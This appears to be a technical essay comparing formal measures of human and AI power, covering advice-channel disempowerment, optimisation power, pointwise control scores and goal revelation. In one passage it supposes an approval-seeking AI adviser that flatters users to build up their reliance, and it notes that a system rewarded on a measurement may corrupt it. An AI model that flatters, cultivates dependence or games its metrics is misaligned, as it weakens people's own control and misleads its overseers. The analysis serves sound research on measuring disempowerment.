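Unlike a partner at the stove, who can act directly, an adviser needs somebody to follow the advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) studies an AI that can only send messages. Each round, the person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they had in mind. The AI's messages can raise ε, as when someone uses a phone for directions, stops checking the route, and after a year can no longer find the way alone.

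In this paper, which appeared in August 2026, the person's power is what they can guarantee. For each goal, one takes the person's best plan and assumes that the adviser sends whatever messages do the most damage to it:

guaranteed value = max over the person's plans of (min over the adviser's messages of the value)

It makes no difference whether the adviser would ever send those messages. Oberman describes this as a numerical version of Pettit's non-domination. To apply it to the junction, suppose the adviser can recommend any of the three moves, and use the three maintenance goals:

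| Goal | At J, ignores all advice | At J, follows a fifth of it | At J, follows all of it | In R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be at J | 10 | 3.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Be in L | 9 | 7.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Be in R | 9 | 7.2 | 0 | 10 |

Following a fifth of the advice harms the goal of being at J the most, because the person has to resist a harmful suggestion at every step. If the person follows all of the advice, the adviser is as dangerous as the partner who could push them into a room. That person can guarantee an average of 3.3 over the three goals from inside the locked room, but only 0.3 from the junction.

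In Oberman's smallest example, a person chooses each round between a task they value, worth 1, and an easier one worth 0. With a reliance of ε on an adviser, they can guarantee themselves 1 − ε per round. If the adviser always recommends the valued task, they get the full 1, but they can still guarantee only 1 − ε.

The paper also has an index of disempowerment, which compares what the person could have attained alone at the start with what they can expect given the adviser's actual messages. For the kind adviser, this index is 0, which indicates no loss, even though the guarantee shows a loss of 0.2 per round at ε = 0.2.

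The difference matters because the person may be relying more and more on an adviser that has done no harm yet. Suppose the adviser seeks approval, and people approve more of an adviser they rely on. A flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 now and raises ε by 1% of the remaining distance to full reliance. With a discount rate of 0.95 and no reliance at the start, the first such message adds a discounted total of 0.097 to later approval in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session. The adviser's best policy therefore includes flattery in the longer session but not in the shorter one. Someone checking on the first day would find no reliance in either case.

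Oberman considers two safeguards that don't depend on the adviser's goodwill. The first is a limit on ε that the conversation cannot change, which sets a minimum for what the person can guarantee. If the limit is 0.2, a person at J who wants to be in R can always count on 7.2. The second is wiping the adviser's memory often enough that it has no reason to build up reliance. Neither safeguard would bring back someone the adviser has already sent into L.

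### Why the adviser gets a different measure

Oberman measures the adviser's power as the furthest it could move the person's future from the one their default behavior would produce without an adviser. The scale runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different future). The distance is total variation, the largest difference between the two futures in the discounted share of time taken up by any set of situations and actions. This is also potential power, since it counts the most effective messages the adviser could send. Unlike the person's measure, which depends on how good the results are for them, the adviser's depends only on how much would change.

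The justification for separate measures is that people want to know what they themselves can still secure, and how far an adviser could push things off course, including by wrecking them. Oberman argues that a single measure would either credit the adviser with the person's own resourcefulness or miss a message that changes nothing yet but closes off options.

The first objection holds up well. Suppose an adviser wants a person to be in R, and the person ignores all advice but is already on the way there. If we measured the adviser's power by the value it could expect for its own goal, it would score 9, the most anyone starting from J could get. Like the lucky voter, the adviser would get what it wants without influencing the outcome. Its power is 0 if we instead measure the change it could cause.

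But the same objection applies to the person's measure. Someone locked in R who wants to be there is guaranteed 10 and can do nothing to affect it. Oberman requires a measure of power to track steering and not luck, and criticises POWER for giving a high score to a state where the outcome is good whatever the agent does. The guaranteed value also gives such a state a high score.

Comparing all goals at once doesn't solve this. Oberman ranks one situation above another only if the guaranteed value is at least as high for every goal. At any discount rate below 1, some goal always favours the state one is already in, so this ordering never ranks two different states and cannot be used to show that J gives more power than R. It can compare different levels of reliance in the same state, and the paper's theorem about reliance requires only that comparison.

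The second objection is weaker. One could measure the person's power by how far they could depart from their own default, which a message that closed off options would reduce. Someone at J who would enter R by default could enter L instead, so they score 1 without an adviser. In the locked room they score 0. This measure is the same for both parties and leaves out luck. But it ignores whether the options are any good, so adding the useless trapdoor to R would again raise the score from 0 to 1. What people can secure for themselves matters more for deciding whether an adviser is safe to use, and this seems a better reason to have two measures than the claim that one would miss something.

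The adviser's measure also depends heavily on the default. If the person follows a fifth of the advice and would otherwise go straight to R, the adviser's power is 0.2. If the person would otherwise stay at J, it is about 0.71, because the adviser gets a new chance at every step. Oberman bases the default on how the person acts at the start, without the adviser, and keeps it fixed. This makes sense at first, but a driver who has followed turn-by-turn directions for a year may have forgotten the way, and the measure would still use as its default a route the driver could no longer find.

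## Measuring the control an agent has actually exercised

A measure of exercised power has to distinguish an agent that walked into R from one that fell in. Information flow from the agent's actual behaviour doesn't work as a measure, because it is zero for an agent that is certain to enter R. A better measure would give that agent a high score and an accidental arrival a score near zero, and its scores wouldn't change when the door locks.

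### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), an AI theorist, proposed a possible measure in the blog post *Measuring Optimization Power*. It needs a ranking of the outcomes by how much the agent wants them, and some way to measure how large a set of outcomes is. If there are finitely many, counting them will do:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes / number at least as good as the one reached)

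An agent that reaches the second best of eight outcomes scores log₂(8/2) = 2 bits. At the junction J, an agent can end up in three places. If it most wants to be in R and enters it, it scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. It would score 0.585 bits for reaching its second choice and 0 for its last.

Empowerment is also 1.585 bits at J and falls to 0 in R, so the agent's score equals the empowerment it gives up.

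Yudkowsky meant the figure as a basis for defining intelligence, and some readers objected to that use. One pointed out that wealth and power also let people achieve unlikely goals. Another comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then achieve far more than Einstein. A measure of exercised power should rise when people use their money, so neither objection matters much for that purpose. A brilliant AI with no way to affect anything outside its own computer would score zero, which is correct for the control it has exercised, though another reader thought it was a mistake.

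Optimisation power also adds up over separate tasks. One reader considered a machine that solves a puzzle with eight positions, one of which is better than all the others. The machine scores 3 bits for the first solution and a total of 6 after the second, although it is no stronger than before. The reader thought the total made more sense as a measure of the optimisation the machine had exerted than as a measure of its power.

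### Bits used and bits remaining

The match between the bits scored and the bits given up has a simple explanation in a deterministic tree, where there are no chance events and every path comes to an end. Treat the junction as a tree with a single choice, so that staying at J is final too. Write N(s) for the number of endings the agent can still reach from s. Then:

log₂ N(start) = log₂ (N(start) / N(now)) + log₂ N(now)

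The left side is what the agent had at the start. The first term on the right is what it has used up by ruling out endings, and the second is what remains. An agent at J still has all 1.585 bits, and once it is in R it has used them all.

In a longer tree, the agent can use its bits at different rates. Take a building with eight rooms, six in the north wing and two in the south, where every door locks behind the agent. Reaching any one room uses 3 bits in total. Going north uses 0.415 bits and leaves 2.585 for the choice of room, while going south uses 2 bits and leaves 1.

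On this accounting, the agent converts potential power into exercised power when it enters R, without losing any overall. POWER and empowerment measure only the potential power that remains. The accounting also quantifies the comparison with someone who buys a house, and Harris's story of a maximiser that gathers POWER and then uses it up.

However, the equation would hold for any positive numbers we assigned to the states, because N(now) cancels. The tree adds only the fact that N never rises, so the bits used are never negative.

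An agent loses options by succeeding only when success is irreversible, as it is when the endings are final. If the doors stay open, an agent that enters R still scores 1.585 bits for reaching its favourite of the three places, but it can walk back out. If it later changes its mind and goes to L, it scores again. An agent whose favourite place is J scores 1.585 bits for staying there and can still go anywhere.

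Even in a tree, the agent can use up more bits than its optimisation power. Suppose it wants to be in one of the two rooms and doesn't mind which. Entering R uses up 1.585 bits but gives it an optimisation power of only log₂(3/2) = 0.585 bits. The agent used the other bit to choose between the rooms. An agent that ranks R last and enters it by mistake also uses up 1.585 bits, but its optimisation power is 0.

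### A random walker in the right room

Suppose an agent at J wants to be in R but picks one of its three moves at random, and by chance it enters R. Its optimisation power is 1.585 bits, the same as for an agent that went there on purpose. It has also used up the same number of bits, so neither measure distinguishes the two agents.

Averaging over many attempts reduces the walker's score, but not to zero. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates optimisation power using a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some default action. It then scores an action by its average optimisation power. The random walker reaches its first, second and third choices equally often, so it averages (1.585 + 0.585 + 0)/3 = 0.72 bits. With many equally likely outcomes, this average approaches 1.44 bits. An agent that does exactly as well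 as the default still scores above zero, because there are no negative scores to offset the lucky results.

Repeated trials are more useful than a single one, because a single surprising outcome can be luck. An agent that enters R in ten separate trials scores 15.85 bits, and a random walker would match that in only one of every 59,049 sets of ten trials, on average. Yudkowsky presents the figure as evidence of optimisation, since it reflects how surprising the outcome would be if nothing were optimising.

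One reader doubted that this measure was even the right way to measure evidence, and likened it to the misuse of p-values. The reader wanted to compare the probability of the exact event with and without an optimiser. For example, if any optimiser would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance would produce a result at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

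A similar ratio can repair the score if it compares the agent's behaviour under its actual goal with its behaviour under the other goals it might have had:

control score = log₂ (P(outcome | goal) / P(outcome))

The numerator is the probability that the agent reaches this outcome when it has this goal. The denominator is the average of that probability over all the goals. In information theory, the quantity is called pointwise mutual information. This report introduces it as a score for exercised control at the junction, and it is not a published measure of power.

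Suppose an agent's goal is equally likely to be at J, in L or in R. A competent agent always reaches its goal, so it enters R with probability 1 if R is its goal and 1/3 overall, and it scores log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits. The random walker enters R with probability 1/3 whatever its goal, so it scores log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that always enters R, regardless of its goal, also scores 0.

The score can also be negative. Suppose an agent goes where it wants 90% of the time and to each of the other two places 5% of the time. It scores 1.43 bits when it wants R and gets there, and −2.74 bits when it wants R and ends up in L.

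Calculating P(outcome | goal) means changing the agent's goal while holding everything else fixed, which can give a different result from looking at a record of past goals and outcomes. Suppose the voter who always agrees with the dictator favours half of all proposed laws. In the record, half of all laws pass, but every law she favours passes, which would give her 1 bit, the same as the dictator. If we change her view and leave his as it was, the law is no more likely to pass, so her score is 0.

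A harder case is an agent that goes into R on purpose when it would have ended up there anyway. Suppose that if anyone tries to stay at J or enter L, a guard at the junction pushes them into R. An agent that wants R walks in before the guard does anything. Its control score is 0, because every goal leads to R. Abizadeh's backward-looking test would count this as a deliberate exercise of power, since the agent got what it favoured through its own intentional action. Treating "walked into R" and "the guard pushed it into R" as different outcomes would raise the score back to 1.585 bits, but it would also give the agent credit for details of the route that it may not care about. The score measures whether the agent's goal made a difference, which is often not what people want to know when they assign praise or blame.

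### Goal revelation

The average control score over all goals and outcomes is the mutual information between goals and outcomes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues study this quantity, which they call *goal revelation*, in their November 2026 paper. It measures how much an observer learns, on average, about a person's goal by watching a whole episode. The episode also includes a robot, which doesn't know the goal but can affect what the person's actions do.

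The paper relates goal revelation to two existing measures, closed-loop empowerment over whole trajectories and Heitzig and Potham's individual power, which combines the person's chances of attaining each possible goal. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues modify individual power so that no goal counts as attained before the person acts. Like the subtraction in POWER, this change excludes whatever the person gets just by starting in a certain state.

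Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from actions to trajectory ≤ empowerment

The middle step holds because the person's goal can affect the world only through their actions. The last step holds because empowerment is a maximum over all the ways the person could behave, including the way they actually behave.

The floor takes more work. Suppose there are N equally likely goals and no episode can satisfy more than one. An observer can guess the person's goal by looking at which goal the episode satisfied. This guess is right at least as often as people attain their goals, and individual power, I, guarantees that the rate is at least 2^I/N. The error rate is therefore at most e = 1 − 2^I/N. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts an error rate into a limit on how uncertain the observer can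 still be. This gives:

floor = log₂ N − h(e) − e × log₂(N − 1)

Here h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. The floor is 0 if e is above (N − 1)/N, which is the error rate of a blind guess.

At the junction, with one move, three equally likely goals, no discounting and ζ = 1, the four quantities in bits are:

| Agent at J | Floor | Goal revelation | Information from actions | Empowerment |
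|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always goes where it wants | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Picks the wrong move one time in ten | 1.016 | 1.016 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Moves at random | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Always enters R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.585 |

Empowerment is the same in every row because it measures potential power. The random walker's actions carry as much information as the competent agent's, but none of that information is about the goal.

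The floor has to lie below empowerment, but individual power itself can be higher. Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is never lower than empowerment for a perfectly rational person with ζ = 1 who makes a single choice and might want any one of the outcomes.

Two of the paper's examples show how far apart these quantities can be. The first is a larger version of the locked rooms. A person stands at a hub with four rooms that lock behind anyone who enters, and a board of seven switches that nobody has any reason to care about. The robot can make either the doors or the switches respond to the person, who has three steps:

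| What responds to the person | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Chance of attaining each goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| The doors | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 1 |

With the switches, the person has eight choices at each step (flip one of seven, or wait), which gives 9 bits over three steps. With the doors, there are 13 possible histories, because the person can enter one of four rooms at one of three times, or never enter. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would give them the switches and keep them out of every room they might want to enter. Adding switches or steps would widen the gap between the two options without limit.

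The second example counts directly against the control score. A person has two possible goals, and an interface delivers what they want nine times in ten. The rest of the time, it fails in a way that doesn't depend on the goal. Goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface's connections are swapped, so that pursuing either goal can only produce the outcome meant for the other, the person never gets what they want. Goal revelation is still 0.9 bits, because an observer who knows about the swap can infer the goal just as well.

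Suppose the only goals at the junction are L and R, and someone has secretly swapped the two doors. An agent that wants R ends up in L, but its control score is log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit, the same as if the doors worked, because its goal still determines where it ends up. It is hard to call this control, and Barry's definition of power would exclude it because the change is not in the direction the agent desires.

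### Counting success against chance

A second theorem in the same paper suggests a further repair. Let *p* be the share of episodes in which people attain the goal they pursued. Let *q* be the chance that an episode satisfies a goal picked at random from the list. Then:

goal revelation ≥ *p* log₂(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

Unlike the first lower bound, this one allows goals to overlap. With three goals, the bound is 1.585 bits for a competent agent (*p* = 1, *q* = 1/3) and 0 for a random walker (*p* = *q* = 1/3). With two goals and swapped doors, *p* is 0 and *q* is 1/2, so the bound is 1 bit, which is still too high. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the sign of *p* − *q* shows whether the agent does better or worse than chance. They don't propose a signed score, but one could make the figure negative whenever *p* is below *q*, which would give the swapped doors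 a score of −1 bit.

This signed figure comes closer to measuring exercised control than anything else in the paper. Someone could calculate it from records of which goal each person pursued and which goals each past episode satisfied, without knowing how people would have behaved with other goals. Suppose a service has ten possible goals. Its users attain theirs 70% of the time, and a typical episode satisfies 1.2 of the ten, so *q* is 0.12. The figure is then 1.32 bits. If the success rate fell to 40% and nothing else changed, it would be 0.36 bits.

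Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using the second floor to monitor how much power people keep as they come to rely on AI systems. They warn against training a system on it, since a system rewarded for a measurement has an incentive to corrupt it. The floor also describes a whole set of episodes, so it can't show whether a particular user succeeded through their own efforts.

The paper states that none of its quantities is "the amount of control the human exerted". Goal revelation can be high even when people always get the wrong thing. Information from actions is zero for a determined person with a known goal. Individual power and empowerment measure potential rather than exercised power.

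In practice, empowerment, goal revelation and the floor often rise and fall together. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each, where a person has eight possible actions and five possible outcomes, all of which are goals. The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of goal revelation and a floor of 0.274 bits. But the same state had the most empowerment and the most goal revelation in only 58% of environments, and the most goal revelation and the highest floor in only 42%. These environments contain no useless switches or swapped connections, so agreement could be much worse in environments that do.

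### Baselines and goals

A measure of exercised power compares what happened with something else that might have happened, and the choice of comparison can decide the result. For optimisation power, the comparison is the default distribution. If R is the agent's favourite place, the score for entering it is:

| Default behaviour at J | Chance of ending up in R by default | Optimisation power |
|---|---|---|
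| Walk into R | 1 | 0 bits |
| Move at random until a door locks | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Make one random move | 1/3 | 1.585 bits |
| Stay at J | 0 | No upper limit |

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) lists baselines that researchers have used, including an agent that takes no action, one that does no optimising and one that always delegates to a human. The delegating baseline gives a score of 0 if the human would have chosen R. In the comments on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, one reader argued that finding the right default distribution is the entire problem, because that distribution already specifies how hard a goal is to achieve. For example, getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, and whoever chooses the default has to build that difference into it.

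Another reader worried that learning more about an agent makes its success less surprising, so someone who knew everything would never see an optimiser. The usual reply is to ask how surprising the result would be without the optimiser, however well one understands the optimiser itself. This works if it is clear what would remain once the optimiser was removed.

The control score uses the distribution of goals as its baseline. Suppose a competent agent wants R with probability 0.95 and L otherwise. It scores 0.07 bits for entering R and 4.32 bits for entering L, although it is equally good at both. If it is certain to want R, it scores 0 for entering R. The same problem ruled out information from actions, because a determined agent's behaviour is as predictable as its goal is here. The probabilities should therefore reflect the goals the agent could have had, rather than an observer's guesses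 about the one it has. Even then, the scores depend on how goals are counted. If "be in R for the warmth" and "be in R for the quiet" count as separate goals, and all four goals are equally likely, the score for entering R falls to 1 bit and the score for entering L rises to 2.

Calculating the score also requires knowing what the agent wanted. If observers infer the goal from the outcome, every agent appears to have succeeded. Yudkowsky gives the example of 30 coin flips that produce a random-looking string. If some mind wanted exactly that string, it exerted 30 bits of optimisation, but nothing about the string shows that any mind wanted it.

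Yudkowsky's answer is that assuming a goal should improve predictions enough to offset the information needed to specify it. At the junction, it takes 1.585 bits to specify which of three places an agent wants, and knowing this saves 1.585 bits in describing where it goes, so the observer gains nothing after one episode. If the agent enters R in ten separate trials, the net saving is 14.3 bits. However, a machine that can only enter R would produce the same record. Yudkowsky similarly points out that we don't need to assume a coin wants anything to explain why it always lands heads. To tell the agent from the machine, an observer would have to see what happens when the goal changes, or know enough about how the agent works to predict it.

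The score also doesn't measure how hard the agent worked. In another comment, an AI wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads. It vaporises the coin, then builds a vast structure around a star to power its search for any sign that the coin survived. It scores about 1 bit, because the coin had an even chance of not landing heads anyway. A simple program that outputs ten million identical bits scores 9,999,999 bits if its goal is for all the bits to match. In these examples, how much the agent controlled differs from how difficult its task was, and the score measures neither if the set of possible outcomes is badly chosen.

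### No information about the next choice

An agent that entered R on purpose keeps its score of 1.585 bits whatever happens afterwards, even if the door locks or someone opens a passage to L. In the eight-room building, an agent that went to the south wing has used 2 bits and one that went to the north wing has used 0.415 bits, but the agent in the north wing can still choose among three times as many rooms.

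Oberman handles a similar problem by splitting a person's loss into the part due to how far the world has already moved and the part due to what they can no longer guarantee from where they are now. Exercised control also needs to be recorded separately, because past success predicts future success only while the agent still has the means to achieve it.
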